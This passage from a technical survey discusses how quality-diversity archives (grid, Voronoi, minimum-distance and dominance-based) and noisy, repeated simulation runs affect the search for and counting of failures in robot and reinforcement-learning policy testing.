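| Number of cells | Cell width | Elites | Coverage | QD-score | Causes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
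| 1 | 1.2 m | E2 | 100% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 m | E2, E3 | 100% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.3 m | E2, E3 | 50% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.1 m | All six | 50% | 3.4 | 3 |
| 120 | 0.01 m | All six | 5% | 3.4 | 3 |

With one cell, the archive keeps only the glass-door crash E2 and loses the five other failures, along with the two other defects they reveal. With 12 cells, it keeps all three defects but counts them as six "distinct" failures. If the search had also found 20 near-copies of E2 in corridors a centimeter or so apart, the finest archive could have counted most of them separately.

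Sorting the same six episodes into finer cells lowers the share of cells filled but raises the number filled and the QD-score. A coverage of 50 percent or a QD-score of 3.4 therefore means little unless the tester also states the cell size.

Splitting cells, like adding an axis, never removes an elite when the log of episodes is fixed, so a tester can sort the same log into archives of several resolutions without running new simulations. Failures that appear only at the finest resolution are the ones to check for near-copies.

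One check is to compare the scenarios behind the elites. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, measured the average distance from each elite's parameters to those of the most similar other elite. This distance shrank during the search in all three of their tasks (a mathematical function, a robot arm and a six-legged robot). So elites with widely spread descriptors can have rather similar parameters. In a failure archive, such elites could be near-copies of each other, or failures that need the same conditions to occur.

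Keeping several entries per cell can reduce the losses from coarse cells. The deep grids in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), for example, store up to D solutions in each cell instead of one. But according to the paper, each cell should gradually fill with similar solutions, so a deep cell in a failure archive might hold ten versions of the same crash.

### Near-copies on either side of a border

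Suppose a grid has a border at a corridor width of 1.2 m. Two glass-door crashes at 1.199 m and 1.201 m land in different cells and count as two, while crashes at 0.9 m and 1.199 m share a cell. This border effect occurs at any resolution, but finer cells have more borders. If two failures differ by δ on an axis with cells of width w, and their position relative to the borders is random, the probability that a border separates them is δ/w, as long as δ is smaller than w. With d such axes, it is:

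P(separated) = 1 − (1 − δ/w)^d

For δ = 1 cm and w = 10 cm, the probability is 10 percent with one axis and 47 percent with six. Where borders cross, a group of near-copies can fill four cells in a two-axis grid and 2⁶ = 64 cells in a six-axis grid.

A tester can reduce the effect by ignoring cell borders when reading the archive. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrieves policies this way, searching the target cell and its neighbors and accepting any policy whose descriptor is within a distance ε of the target. A tester could use the same rule to group neighboring failures before counting them. But the tester has to choose ε, and a chain of small steps can put failures that are far apart in the same group.

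### A fixed number of cells for any number of axes

Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, replaced the grid with a set of k centers. Each center's cell contains all descriptors that are closer to it than to any other center. In a centroidal Voronoi tessellation, each center is also the average position of its cell, which spreads the centers evenly. The method approximates such a division as follows:

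1. Sample: it draws a large number of random points from the descriptor space.
2. Start: it places k centers at random.
3. Assign: it assigns each sampled point to the nearest center.
4. Move: it moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats steps 3 and 4.
5. File: during the search, it puts each new solution in the cell of the nearest center, where the solution competes with the current elite.

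Steps 1 to 4 run once, before the search. The tester sets the number of cells, k, directly, so it stays at 5,000 whether the descriptor has two numbers or a thousand.

The sampled points have to be realistic, or many centers will represent impossible behavior. In one task, the descriptor consisted of a robot's positions at many moments, and the robot could move at most 2 units per step. Vassiliades and colleagues drew its position at step 42, for example, from within 84 units of the start. They then drew the other positions so that the robot could travel between them.

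### Results in a maze and on six legs

In that task, a simulated robot had to find its way to the center of a maze. Vassiliades and colleagues described each run by between 1 and 500 positions, with two coordinates each, and allowed 200,000 evaluations per search. These are the median shares of cells filled in 30 runs:

| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells in the grid | Filled, grid | Filled, 5,000 Voronoi cells |
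|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 50 | Too many to store | – | 38% |
| 250 | Too many to store | – | 36% |
| 1,000 | Too many to store | – | 36% |

With 50 numbers and only two intervals each, the grid would have needed 4,096 terabytes just to list its cells.

The million-cell grid was only 0.5 percent full, but it had about 5,200 filled cells, more than the 3,600 in the smallest grid, which was 72 percent full. Vassiliades and colleagues then made 16 versions of the arena, each with only one route to the goal left open, and tried every archived controller in each version. The best controller from each archive, including the nearly empty grid, typically came within 10 units of the goal in an arena 1,000 units wide.

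The six-legged robot gave a different result. Here the score was walking speed, and Vassiliades and colleagues also tested the archived gaits after removing one leg at a time:

| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells in the grid | Best speed in m/s: grid, Voronoi | Best speed with a leg missing: grid, Voronoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21, 0.45 | 0.18, 0.31 |
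| 24 | 16.8 million | 0.16, 0.44 | 0.15, 0.32 |
| 36 | Too many to store | –, 0.44 | –, 0.32 |

The Voronoi archives had 10,000 cells each. Vassiliades and colleagues attribute the difference to how parents are chosen. MAP-Elites picks parents with equal probability from all filled cells, so in a huge archive it rarely returns to a good solution to improve it. A failure search with too many cells would have the same problem, collecting many mild failures and seldom making any of them more severe.

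More cells don't always help in a Voronoi archive either. In the maze, the best result improved as the number of cells rose from 5 to 5,000, but an archive of 50 cells had a higher share of good solutions than one of 500 or 5,000. For the intact six-legged robot, the best speed was about the same from 10 to 10,000 cells and significantly lower with 100,000. With a leg missing, 10,000 cells gave the best result and 10 gave the worst.

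### Distances in many dimensions

With a fixed k, cells get wider as axes are added. If every axis runs from 0 to 1 and there are 5,000 cells, a cube with the volume of an average cell has sides of 0.014 with two axes, 0.43 with ten and 0.65 with twenty. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) point out in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* that a search then has to change a solution substantially to reach another cell. In a failure archive, wide cells can also merge failures that differ considerably on several axes.

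Distances also become more alike, relative to their average, as the number of axes grows. For two random points with coordinates between 0 and 1, the average distance is about √(d/6), where d is the number of axes, while the standard deviation stays near 0.24. With two axes, the standard deviation is almost half the average distance. With 100 axes, the average is about 4.1, so most pairs are nearly the same distance apart, and a point's nearest center is only slightly closer than many others.

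Vassiliades and colleagues tried a distance that preserves more contrast:

distance(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p)^(1/p), for i = 1 … d

Replacing the usual Euclidean distance (p = 2) with p = 0.5 made no significant difference in the maze or when the six-legged robot had lost a leg. One likely reason is that positions along a path depend on one another, so the descriptors vary in far fewer ways than their length suggests. Unrelated scenario settings, such as lamp brightness and floor color, don't have this advantage.

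### Axes with different units

In a regular grid, each axis has its own borders, so it doesn't matter whether the tester measures corridor width in meters or centimeters. The units do matter in any archive based on distances.

Suppose the delivery robot's descriptor consists of run time, from 0 to 300 seconds, and corridor width, from 0.9 to 2.0 m, and the tester places 100 centers without rescaling the axes. Corridor widths differ by at most 1.1, which is negligible next to the 300-unit range of run times, so the centers line up about 3 seconds apart along the run-time axis. Every cell then covers all corridor widths, so the archive effectively has one axis.

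The usual remedy is to scale each axis by its range:

b′ = (b − min) / (max − min)

With this scaling, 100 centers give about ten divisions per axis. But a single run of 3,000 seconds would squeeze all the other runs into a tenth of the scale. Zohdinasab and colleagues put all results on one map by applying the same formula with the lowest and highest values that any of the compared tools produced. An extreme result from one tool can therefore change how many cells another tool fills.

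Axes with equal ranges can still differ in importance. A tester who considers corridor width more informative than run time can stretch the width axis, which gives it more divisions and leaves fewer for the other.

### Archives with a minimum distance

AURORA's archive keeps entries at least a minimum distance apart instead of using cells. In Cully and Demiris's version, which calls this distance l, a new solution that is too close to its nearest neighbor can replace that neighbor only if the new solution's second-nearest neighbor is more than l away.

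An earlier rule used the average distance to several neighbors, which let near-copies in. If a new failure is 0.01 from one entry and 0.9 from two others, its average distance is 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. Cully and Demiris also wanted to prevent erosion, in which better solutions near the middle of the archive gradually replace those at its edge. In their version, a less novel solution can replace an old one only if its novelty is lower by a limited percentage and its score is higher by a larger percentage. The resulting archives had coverage and quality similar to those of grids.

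Without borders, the order in which failures arrive matters. Suppose l is 0.2 m and the search finds failures at corridor widths of 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30 m, with the one at 1.15 m by far the worst. If that failure arrives first, it keeps the other two out, but if it arrives last, the archive rejects it because it is too close to both of them.

The distance l is hard to choose, and one value may not suit the whole descriptor space. *Cluster-Elites*, another alternative, moves its cell centers to follow the solutions found so far. In software testing, *TopoMap* (2025) uses clusters of test inputs as regions instead of a grid of features. It selects among possible maps with a neural network that imitates human judgments.

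### Dominated Novelty Search

Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, use neither cells nor a minimum distance. Their method scores each solution by its distance from better ones:

1. For each solution, it finds all solutions with a higher score.
2. It calculates the distance to each of them in descriptor space.
3. It averages the k smallest distances. The best solution has none above it, so its value is infinite.

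The archive then keeps the N solutions with the highest values. Here is the result for the delivery robot's failures with k = 1 and impact speed as the descriptor:

| Failure | Failure score | Impact speed (m/s) | Nearest worse failure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2, misread glass door | 0.9 | 1.4 | None | Infinite |
| E4, misread glass door | 0.5 | 0.4 | E2 | 1.0 |
| E5, endless loop | 0.4 | 0 | E4 | 0.4 |
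| E3, late braking | 0.7 | 1.6 | E2 | 0.2 |
| E1, late braking | 0.6 | 1.5 | E2 or E3 | 0.1 |
| E6, endless loop | 0.3 | 0 | E5 | 0 |

With N = 3, the archive keeps E2, E4 and E5, the same elites as the three-cell grid of impact speeds. With N = 4, it also keeps E3, so it contains examples of all three defects. The grid kept only E2 because it put E2 and E3 in the same cell, as both had impact speeds above 1 m/s.

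Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared the method with MAP-Elites, Cluster-Elites and a minimum-distance archive on robot control tasks, with ten runs each. It beat Cluster-Elites and the minimum-distance archive on all three walking tasks. It beat MAP-Elites on the two tasks where some cells were unreachable, for example because of obstacles, and did about as well on the third. In a maze with up to 30 recorded positions per run, it beat MAP-Elites at every descriptor length.

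These were searches for good policies, so the comparison doesn't test whether the method is also better at finding failures. The method suits outcome descriptors in principle, because the tester doesn't have to know which outcomes the policy can produce. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe it as free of hard-to-tune parameters, but the tester still has to set N and k and scale the axes.

### Does resolution change what a search finds?

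Cell size also affects which solutions a search can build on. In a coarse grid, a slightly mutated solution usually falls in its parent's cell and survives only if it scores higher. In a fine grid, it can fall in a new cell and become a parent itself.

*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) compared grids of 100 × 100 and 500 × 500 cells on mathematical test problems. CMA-ME did no better than MAP-Elites on the coarse grid, but on the fine grid it beat both MAP-Elites and MAP-Elites (line), a variant that also moves an elite along the line between it and another elite. The finer grid raised the share of cells filled by MAP-Elites and CMA-ME but lowered it for MAP-Elites (line).

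*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) instead reports that both versions of MAP-Elites did worse as resolution increased, because they had more elites to mutate. The comparison used QD-score, which may partly explain the difference. The paper's own method, CMA-MAE, gradually raises the threshold for entering each cell. It performed equally well at all resolutions, but only when the thresholds rose faster in finer archives. If each cell is split into four, they have to rise four times as fast.

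On much smaller maps, *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) found that 5 × 5 cells generally worked better than 7 × 7, and 7 × 7 better than 9 × 9. But the 5 × 5 map had especially poor coverage on one of the robots, and mutation size mattered more than map size.

A search can also change resolution as it runs. In their experiment with 20 million evaluations, Mouret and Clune went from 64 × 64 cells to 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 512 × 512. The coarse grid concentrates the early search on a few thousand elites, and the finer grids later make room for more variety. In a failure search, however, the coarse early grid could discard the only example of a defect, and splitting the cell later would not bring it back.

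Few experiments seem to vary cell size in failure search itself. Zohdinasab and colleagues come close, because they counted both the failures and the map cells those failures filled. For the self-driving car, they tried five pairs of features as map axes, with up to 25 intervals per axis. The average number of failures per run ranged from 140 to 213. These failures filled 53.4 cells when the axes were the car's position in its lane and the variation in its steering, but as few as 10.5 with another pair.

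DeepJanus, an earlier tool, found 5.2 failures on average, so DeepHyperion's lead in total failures doesn't depend on how finely the map divides them. But the total counts near-copies as separate failures. Sorting the same failures into maps with 5, 10 and 50 intervals would have shown how much of the variety depends on the choice of 25 intervals.

### Measuring an archive without counting cells

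One way to compare methods that use different archives is to place all their results on a separate reference map. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) uses a map of 100 × 100 cells that also records solutions the search rejected. The paper notes that this map favors the method whose own archive has nearly the same axes. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reduce this advantage by placing the centers of their reference cells at random. Both approaches count cells, so the result depends on how many cells the map has.

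*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) suggests using the average distance to the nearest neighbors as a measure for descriptors with many dimensions. This measure doesn't require cells, but it doesn't take the score into account.

Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *A Discretization-Free Metric For Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms*, start from a user who wants a good solution near a particular descriptor value. They draw random target values and random weights w, which represent how much deviation the user tolerates. For a failure archive, the value for target t can take this form:

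value(t, w) = max [f(x) − w · ‖b(x) − t‖], over all x in the archive

Suppose the target is a corridor 1.1 m wide. The endless loop E5 occurs at exactly this width and scores 0.4, while the glass-door crash E2 is 0.1 m away and scores 0.9. With w = 1, E2 has the higher value, 0.8. With w = 6, E2's value falls to 0.3, below E5's 0.4. Averaging the highest value over many targets and weights gives the Continuous Quality Diversity score. Kent and colleagues also propose a measure that covers all the best trade-offs between score and distance.

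Hedayatian and Nikolaidis replace the QD-score with an integral in which each solution's influence fades with distance:

v(b) = max f(xᵢ) · exp(−‖b − b(xᵢ)‖² / 2σ²), over all xᵢ in the archive

Soft QD-score = ∫ v(b) db, over the whole descriptor space

This removes the border effect. Suppose corridor width is the only axis, σ is 0.1 m, and the archive has two failures with equal scores. If they are 1 cm apart, together they contribute 1.04 times as much as one alone, wherever they lie on the axis. If they are 40 cm apart, they contribute 1.95 times as much. A grid would count the close pair as one failure or two, depending on whether a cell border falls between them.

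The Vendi score, the estimate of the number of different behaviors in the AutoQD comparison, also needs no cells. It builds a matrix of the similarities between all n entries, divides it by n and uses the eigenvalues λᵢ:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

The score for two entries is 2 if their similarity is 0, 1.22 if it is 0.9, and 1 if they are identical. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports this score alongside coverage on archives of 512 or 1,024 Voronoi cells.

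These measures still require a scale, σ. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that as σ approaches 0, their score approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, up to a constant factor. Near-copies therefore count as separate failures when σ is very small, while a very large σ merges almost all failures. The tester can recompute the score for many values of σ without running new simulations and check whether one method scores higher than another at all of them.

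## What happens when the same scenario gives different results on each run?

Every archive and measure described so far gives a scenario one failure score and one descriptor. This works if running the scenario again produces the same trajectory. Otherwise, one run may not show what the scenario usually leads to, or how often it leads to a failure. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, write this as:

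f ~ D_f(x), b ~ D_b(x)

Each run of scenario x draws a score f from one probability distribution and a descriptor b from another. Ordinary quality-diversity search is the special case in which every run of a scenario gives the same score and descriptor.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from the simulated world. People in the delivery robot's building may choose their routes at random, the robot's wheels may slip, and its sensors may be noisy. The policy can add more variation, since many policies assign a probability to each action and then choose an action at random according to those probabilities. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues note in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* that randomness in both agents and environments makes trained policies hard to test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives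 the example of an elevator controller whose behavior varies even in a deterministic simulation, because it assigns elevators with a genetic algorithm that relies on random mutations.

The simulator can also introduce unintended variation. It may run physics, graphics and the policy as parallel processes whose timing depends on how busy the computer is. If a camera image reaches the delivery robot's policy one step late, the robot may brake one step late.

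What a failure means depends on why the runs differ. If people in the real building vary their routes, a crash in one run out of ten is a real hazard. A crash that happens only when the test computer is overloaded may never happen to the real robot, although real robots have processing delays too.

### Driving simulators with inconsistent verdicts

Much of the evidence on unintended variation comes from CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated CARLA tests with identical starting conditions and events and found significant variation between runs. Even a small deviation in a road user's path can turn a near miss into a crash. The paper recommends using the largest deviation in any road user's path to find out which sources of variation a tester has to control.

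A test is flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the test or the system. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which one third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, for reasons including software bugs and the graphics engine. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), only 1 to 5 percent of the tests were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failure. They discarded these tests, which makes a dataset cleaner but also removes every real failure that happens only occasionally.

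*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and giving more trust to matching verdicts. This can expose errors specific to one simulator, but it works badly for occasional failures. If a scenario fails in 10 percent of runs in each simulator, independently, both runs pass 81 percent of the time and both fail 1 percent of the time, so nearly all matching verdicts will label the scenario safe.

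Repeating tests is also slow. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each. At that speed, 5,000 tests take 45 days on one simulator, and running each test ten times takes nearly 15 months.

### Lucky scores

Suppose 100 scenarios each belong to a different cell, and each fails in 10 percent of runs. If the tester runs every scenario once, about 10 fail and enter the archive as failures. If the tester then repeats those 10, about one fails again. All 100 scenarios are still equally likely to fail, so the nine that passed on the second run were not false alarms, and the 90 that passed on the first run are not safe.

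When scenarios compete for the same cell, the winner tends to be one whose measured score is too high by chance. Suppose 100 scenarios in one cell all have a true failure score of 0.5, and each measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 such measurements is on average 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the elite will have a recorded score of about 0.75. A worse failure with a true score of 0.7 then has about a 31 percent chance of measuring above 0.75 and taking the cell.

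MAP-Elites doesn't run an elite again, so the inflated score stays until a higher measurement replaces it. Mutation makes this worse because the algorithm keeps trying near-copies of its elites, and eventually one of them scores higher by chance. In three of the four robot tasks that Flageat and Cully tested, MAP-Elites overestimated its archive more than a version that tried only new random solutions.

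### Scenarios in the wrong cell

Noise in the descriptor affects where a scenario is placed in the archive. Outcome descriptors such as impact speed, and any learned descriptor computed from the trajectory, are subject to such noise, but scenario descriptors are not.

Suppose a scenario's true descriptor lies at a random position within a cell of width w, and each run adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that one run puts the scenario in the right cell on one axis is:

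P = 2Φ(w/σ) − 1 − 2(σ/w) · [φ(0) − φ(w/σ)]

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. With d axes and independent noise on each, the probability is Pᵈ. Averaging n runs reduces σ to σ/√n. If σ is half a cell width, the results are:

| Runs averaged | One axis | Two axes | Six axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 26% |
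| 16 | 90% | 81% | 53% |

Noise therefore limits how small an archive's cells can usefully be. If the tester halves the cell width, they need four times as many runs to assign each scenario to a cell with the same accuracy.

A severe crash placed in the wrong cell of a failure archive can also keep out a milder failure that belongs there. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a walking robot. The robot moves fast on four legs, but a faulty sensor once records it as using three. Its gait then takes the cell for three-legged gaits, and no real three-legged gait is fast enough to replace it.

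Scenarios whose outcomes vary widely between runs have an advantage in such an archive. Flageat and Cully cite Engebraaten and colleagues, who found that MAP-Elites favors solutions with high descriptor variance because they easily spread into several cells. So one unpredictable scenario and its near-copies could fill many cells of a failure archive and look like many distinct failures.

### When the average matches no run

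Averaging works well if the runs scatter around one typical outcome. Suppose instead that the delivery robot swerves 1 m to the left in about half its runs and 1 m to the right in the rest. The mean offset is close to 0, as it is for a robot that stays in the center of its lane. More runs don't help, because they tend to bring the mean even closer to 0.

The median isn't much better. It is 1 m left or right, whichever happened more often, or usually the midpoint, 0, if the runs split equally. If the descriptor has two axes, taking the median of each separately can also produce a combination that never occurred. For example, the runs (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) have the medians (0, 0).

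Flageat and Cully used separate medians and noted this weakness. They mentioned the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all runs, as an alternative, but it takes much longer to compute. It also wouldn't help with the swerving robot, because on a single axis it is the same as the ordinary median.

Using the median score can also hide failures. If a scenario scores 0.9 in the 10 percent of runs that end in a crash and 0.1 in the rest, its median score is 0.1 and its mean is 0.18. A tester who files scenarios by their median score will miss failures that happen in fewer than half of the runs.

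A tester can fix this by adding the spread of the outcomes as an axis. The swerving robot then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m, while the robot that drives straight has 0 for both. The tester can also store the whole distribution, for example as the share of runs that land in each cell. AutoQD similarly averages how often the agent visits each state, but it combines all the runs, so it can't distinguish a robot that swerves left in half its runs and right in the others from one that spends half of every run on each side.

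The tester could also file individual episodes instead of scenarios. The left swerve and the right swerve would then have separate cells, each with a recording of an actual run. The archive would show what can go wrong but not how often, so the tester would have to estimate each elite's failure rate separately.

The failure rate can itself be an axis. This would keep a scenario that always fails from replacing one that fails occasionally, since their failures may well have different causes. But estimating a rate takes many runs. If a scenario that fails 10 percent of the time runs ten times, there is a 35 percent chance of seeing no failures, a 39 percent chance of seeing one, and a 26 percent chance of seeing two or more. It takes 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the failure score is also an average over the same runs, the axis will be closely tied to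 the score, with the drawbacks described earlier.

### Re-running the finished archive

An archive built from single runs can look better than it is. Researchers therefore evaluate noisy searches on a corrected archive:

1. They run every elite many more times.
2. They calculate its mean or median score and descriptor.
3. They move it to the cell for that descriptor.
4. If several elites land in the same cell, they keep the one with the highest corrected score.

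The corrected archive is usually smaller. Flageat and Cully measure the drop as:

loss = (QD-score − corrected QD-score) / QD-score

If an archive has a QD-score of 2.8 before correction and 2.1 after it, the loss is 25 percent.

*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* re-ran archives 50 times on a mathematical function, a robot arm and a six-legged robot, with about 10,000 cells each and Gaussian noise in both score and descriptor. Fewer than 20 percent of the elites from ordinary MAP-Elites were in the right cell, while about 80 percent of the cells were correct with Deep-Grid, the paper's method. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Deep-Grid stores many solutions in each cell and the 50 runs drew from all of them. A single solution from a Deep-Grid cell may be less reliable than the cell's average.

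Flageat and Cully compared repeat counts from 16 to 16,384 and found that using more than 512 made little difference. They also saw no major difference between the mean and the median. For an archive with 2,500 filled cells, 512 repeats per cell take 1.28 million runs, or more than 31 years at 13 minutes each. Testers with slow simulators can re-run only the elites they plan to inspect.

Correcting the archive by the median would also remove every failure that occurs in fewer than half of the runs, including real defects. A search for good policies can discard a solution that did well once by luck, but a policy that crashed even once in testing has a real defect if the randomness is realistic. Testers should therefore keep every original failure and add its estimated failure rate.

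### How should a search spend its repeated runs?

The simplest approach is fixed resampling, in which every scenario runs N times and enters the archive with its average score and descriptor. The football study did this with four repetitions. But if a search is limited to 1,024 runs per generation and uses eight for each scenario, it can try only 128 new scenarios instead of 1,024. Most repeats also go to scenarios that the archive will reject.

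Other methods concentrate the repeats on promising candidates or avoid them:

| Method | How it deals with noise | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed resampling | Runs every candidate N times | Spends runs on poor candidates |
| Adaptive sampling | Re-runs an elite whenever a challenger loses to it, and lets a challenger win only after equally many runs | Runs largely one after another, so it is slow on parallel hardware |
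| Archive-sampling | Re-runs everything in the archive once per generation | Needs a small archive or a large budget |
| Parallel-Adaptive-sampling | Does the same and gives new candidates as many runs as a typical elite has had | Takes longer than Archive-sampling |
| Deep-Grid | Runs each candidate once, keeps many per cell, and lets new ones replace old ones at random | Can discard the best solution in a cell |
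| Extract-MAP-Elites | Uses a quarter of its runs to re-test elites | Leaves fewer runs for new candidates |

In 2019, Justesen, Risi and Mouret proposed two versions of adaptive sampling. One leaves an elite in its original cell even if later runs show that it belongs elsewhere, and the other moves it. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* found that the version without moves did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. Repeated runs confirmed that the elites had high scores, so lucky newcomers could no longer replace elites that were in the wrong cells. The version with moves did about as well as running every candidate 50 times, with fewer runs.

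When an elite moves out of its cell, the cell could become empty, so several methods keep runners-up in each cell. Deep-Grid relies on them more heavily. It picks parents from a cell in proportion to their scores, and the similar solutions that gather in a cell together approximate repeated runs of one solution. Random replacement is a risk for failure search because it can delete a cell's only example of a defect.

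Flageat and Cully compared most of these methods on an arm, a six-legged robot and two simulated walking tasks, Walker and Ant. They gave each method the same number of runs per generation and judged it by its corrected QD-score and how long it took to reach a stable result. Deep-Grid was the best overall choice in every task except Ant, the hardest. On Ant, Archive-sampling and Parallel-Adaptive-sampling were clearly better if the budget was large enough to use them.

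Fixed resampling performed surprisingly badly. With the smallest budget, 256 runs per generation, it did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suspect that it rejects unreliable solutions before mutation can turn them into reliable ones. Likewise, in testing, a scenario that makes the agent fail in one run out of ten may be a few mutations away from one that always does, and a search that kept only consistent failures from the start would discard it.

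Extract-MAP-Elites, the newest of these methods, is designed to avoid both problems. With 128 runs per generation, it tests 96 new candidates and takes 32 solutions out of the archive to re-run. It adds the new results to those solutions' earlier ones, then files them again together with the new candidates. Each cell holds up to eight solutions, and higher-ranked solutions in a cell are more likely to be re-run. Flageat and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best existing method on every standard task they tried, and they recommend it as a first choice for a new noisy problem.

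In all these comparisons, the goal was to find good robot controllers. A tester can use the same methods to search for scenarios instead, but the results don't show which method finds the most defects.

### Favoring results that repeat

Re-running a solution gives a better estimate of what it does, but it doesn't make its behavior more consistent. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, introduced ARIA, which takes a finished archive and modifies the solutions so that they return to their cells more often. For a cell C with center c, it maximizes the average over many runs of:

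o = f, if b is in C
o = f_min − ‖b − c‖, if b is outside C

Here f_min is the lowest possible score, so a run that lands in the cell always counts for more than one that misses it, however well the miss scores. ARIA first improves the solutions it already has. It then copies solutions from filled cells next to empty ones and tries to move the copies into the empty cells.

Grillotti and colleagues tested ARIA on archives of 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells and re-ran every solution 1,024 times. The P-score in the table below adds up each solution's probability of landing in its own cell, so both scores have a maximum of 1,024. Each entry gives the corrected QD-score first and the P-score second:

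| Method | Arm | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 506; 319 | 118; 13 | 67; 20 |
| Fixed resampling, 32 runs each | 534; 254 | 307; 33 | 169; 124 |
| Fixed resampling with a penalty for spread | 538; 259 | 283; 61 | 186; 175 |
| ARIA, starting from MAP-Elites | 722; 653 | 766; 454 | 81; 562 |

The Ant result shows how unreliable the MAP-Elites archive was. Each cell can contribute at most 1 to the QD-score, so a score of 118 requires at least about 118 filled cells. The P-score was only 13, so the average solution landed in its own cell in at most about 11 percent of runs.

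ARIA had the highest P-score on all three tasks, but its QD-score on Walker was lower than that of either form of resampling. Grillotti and colleagues attribute this to the poor archive it started from, and ARIA did better on Walker from other starting points. ARIA also needs many runs, up to 430 million. These took ten hours on a fast graphics processor for Ant, and few simulators used in testing are nearly that fast.

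Repeatability can conflict with the score. A robot that runs very fast may fall more often than one that walks. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* that neither is better in general, and offer two algorithms that let the user set a preference between score and repeatability.

Whether a tester should favor repeatable failures depends on the purpose of the testing. Repeatable failures are easier to debug, and they make it easy to check whether a fix has worked. But a search that favors them will move away from occasional failures, which ordinary testing is most likely to miss.

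### Repeated runs as a source of descriptors

Most of these methods treat variation between runs as an obstacle. In the 2026 journal article *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni and colleagues use it to build the descriptor. In their 2024 study, they fixed all chance effects and chose separate axes for each task. In the new article, they use the variation between runs to derive generic axes that require no knowledge of the task.

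Mazouni and colleagues compared two quality-diversity algorithms with an existing policy-testing tool in three environments. The quality-diversity algorithms found a more diverse set of faults than the existing tool, and not significantly fewer faults. They also examined how much the results depend on the definition of the axes and the number of runs per test. They conclude that quality-diversity testing doesn't necessarily require knowledge of the task, because it can work with generic descriptors taken from repeated runs.

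A simple descriptor of this type would be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all runs of a scenario. A scenario where the agent always earns 0.5 has the same mean as one where it earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, but a different standard deviation. These axes would separate consistent failures from occasional ones, but they wouldn't show what went wrong, since the delivery robot could be equally inconsistent when it brakes late and when it misreads a door.

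A descriptor based on the spread of results across runs is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the number of runs. With Gaussian noise, a standard deviation calculated from 5 runs is typically off by about 35 percent, and one from 50 runs by about 10 percent. With few runs, scenarios would move between cells by chance, as they do with any noisy outcome descriptor.

### Fixing the random seed

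A simulator produces its random events from a starting number called the seed. If the tester reuses the same seed, the simulator draws the same random numbers, so a scenario should give the same result on every run. The search then needs only one run per scenario, and engineers can replay any failure exactly.

The seed controls only the randomness that the simulator draws from it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* points out that common simulators vary from run to run, partly because of parallel processes and graphics, even though seeds are supposed to make them repeatable. A policy that draws its own random numbers also needs a fixed seed. The tester can check whether results are repeatable by running a few scenarios twice and comparing the trajectories.

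Even when it works, a fixed seed limits what the search can find. Of the 100 scenarios that each fail in 10 percent of runs, about 10 will fail under a given seed. Those 10 fail again on every repeat with that seed, so their failures look perfectly reliable, but only about one of them would fail under a new seed. The other 90 pass on every repeat with the original seed. If the tester tries five different seeds, each scenario has a 41 percent chance of failing at least once, and with 22 seeds the chance is 90 percent.

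A whole defect can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot fails to notice people who step out of a doorway on its left. If the seed determines when people leave their rooms, and under the chosen seed nobody comes out on the left as the robot passes, no change to the corridor's width will reveal the defect.

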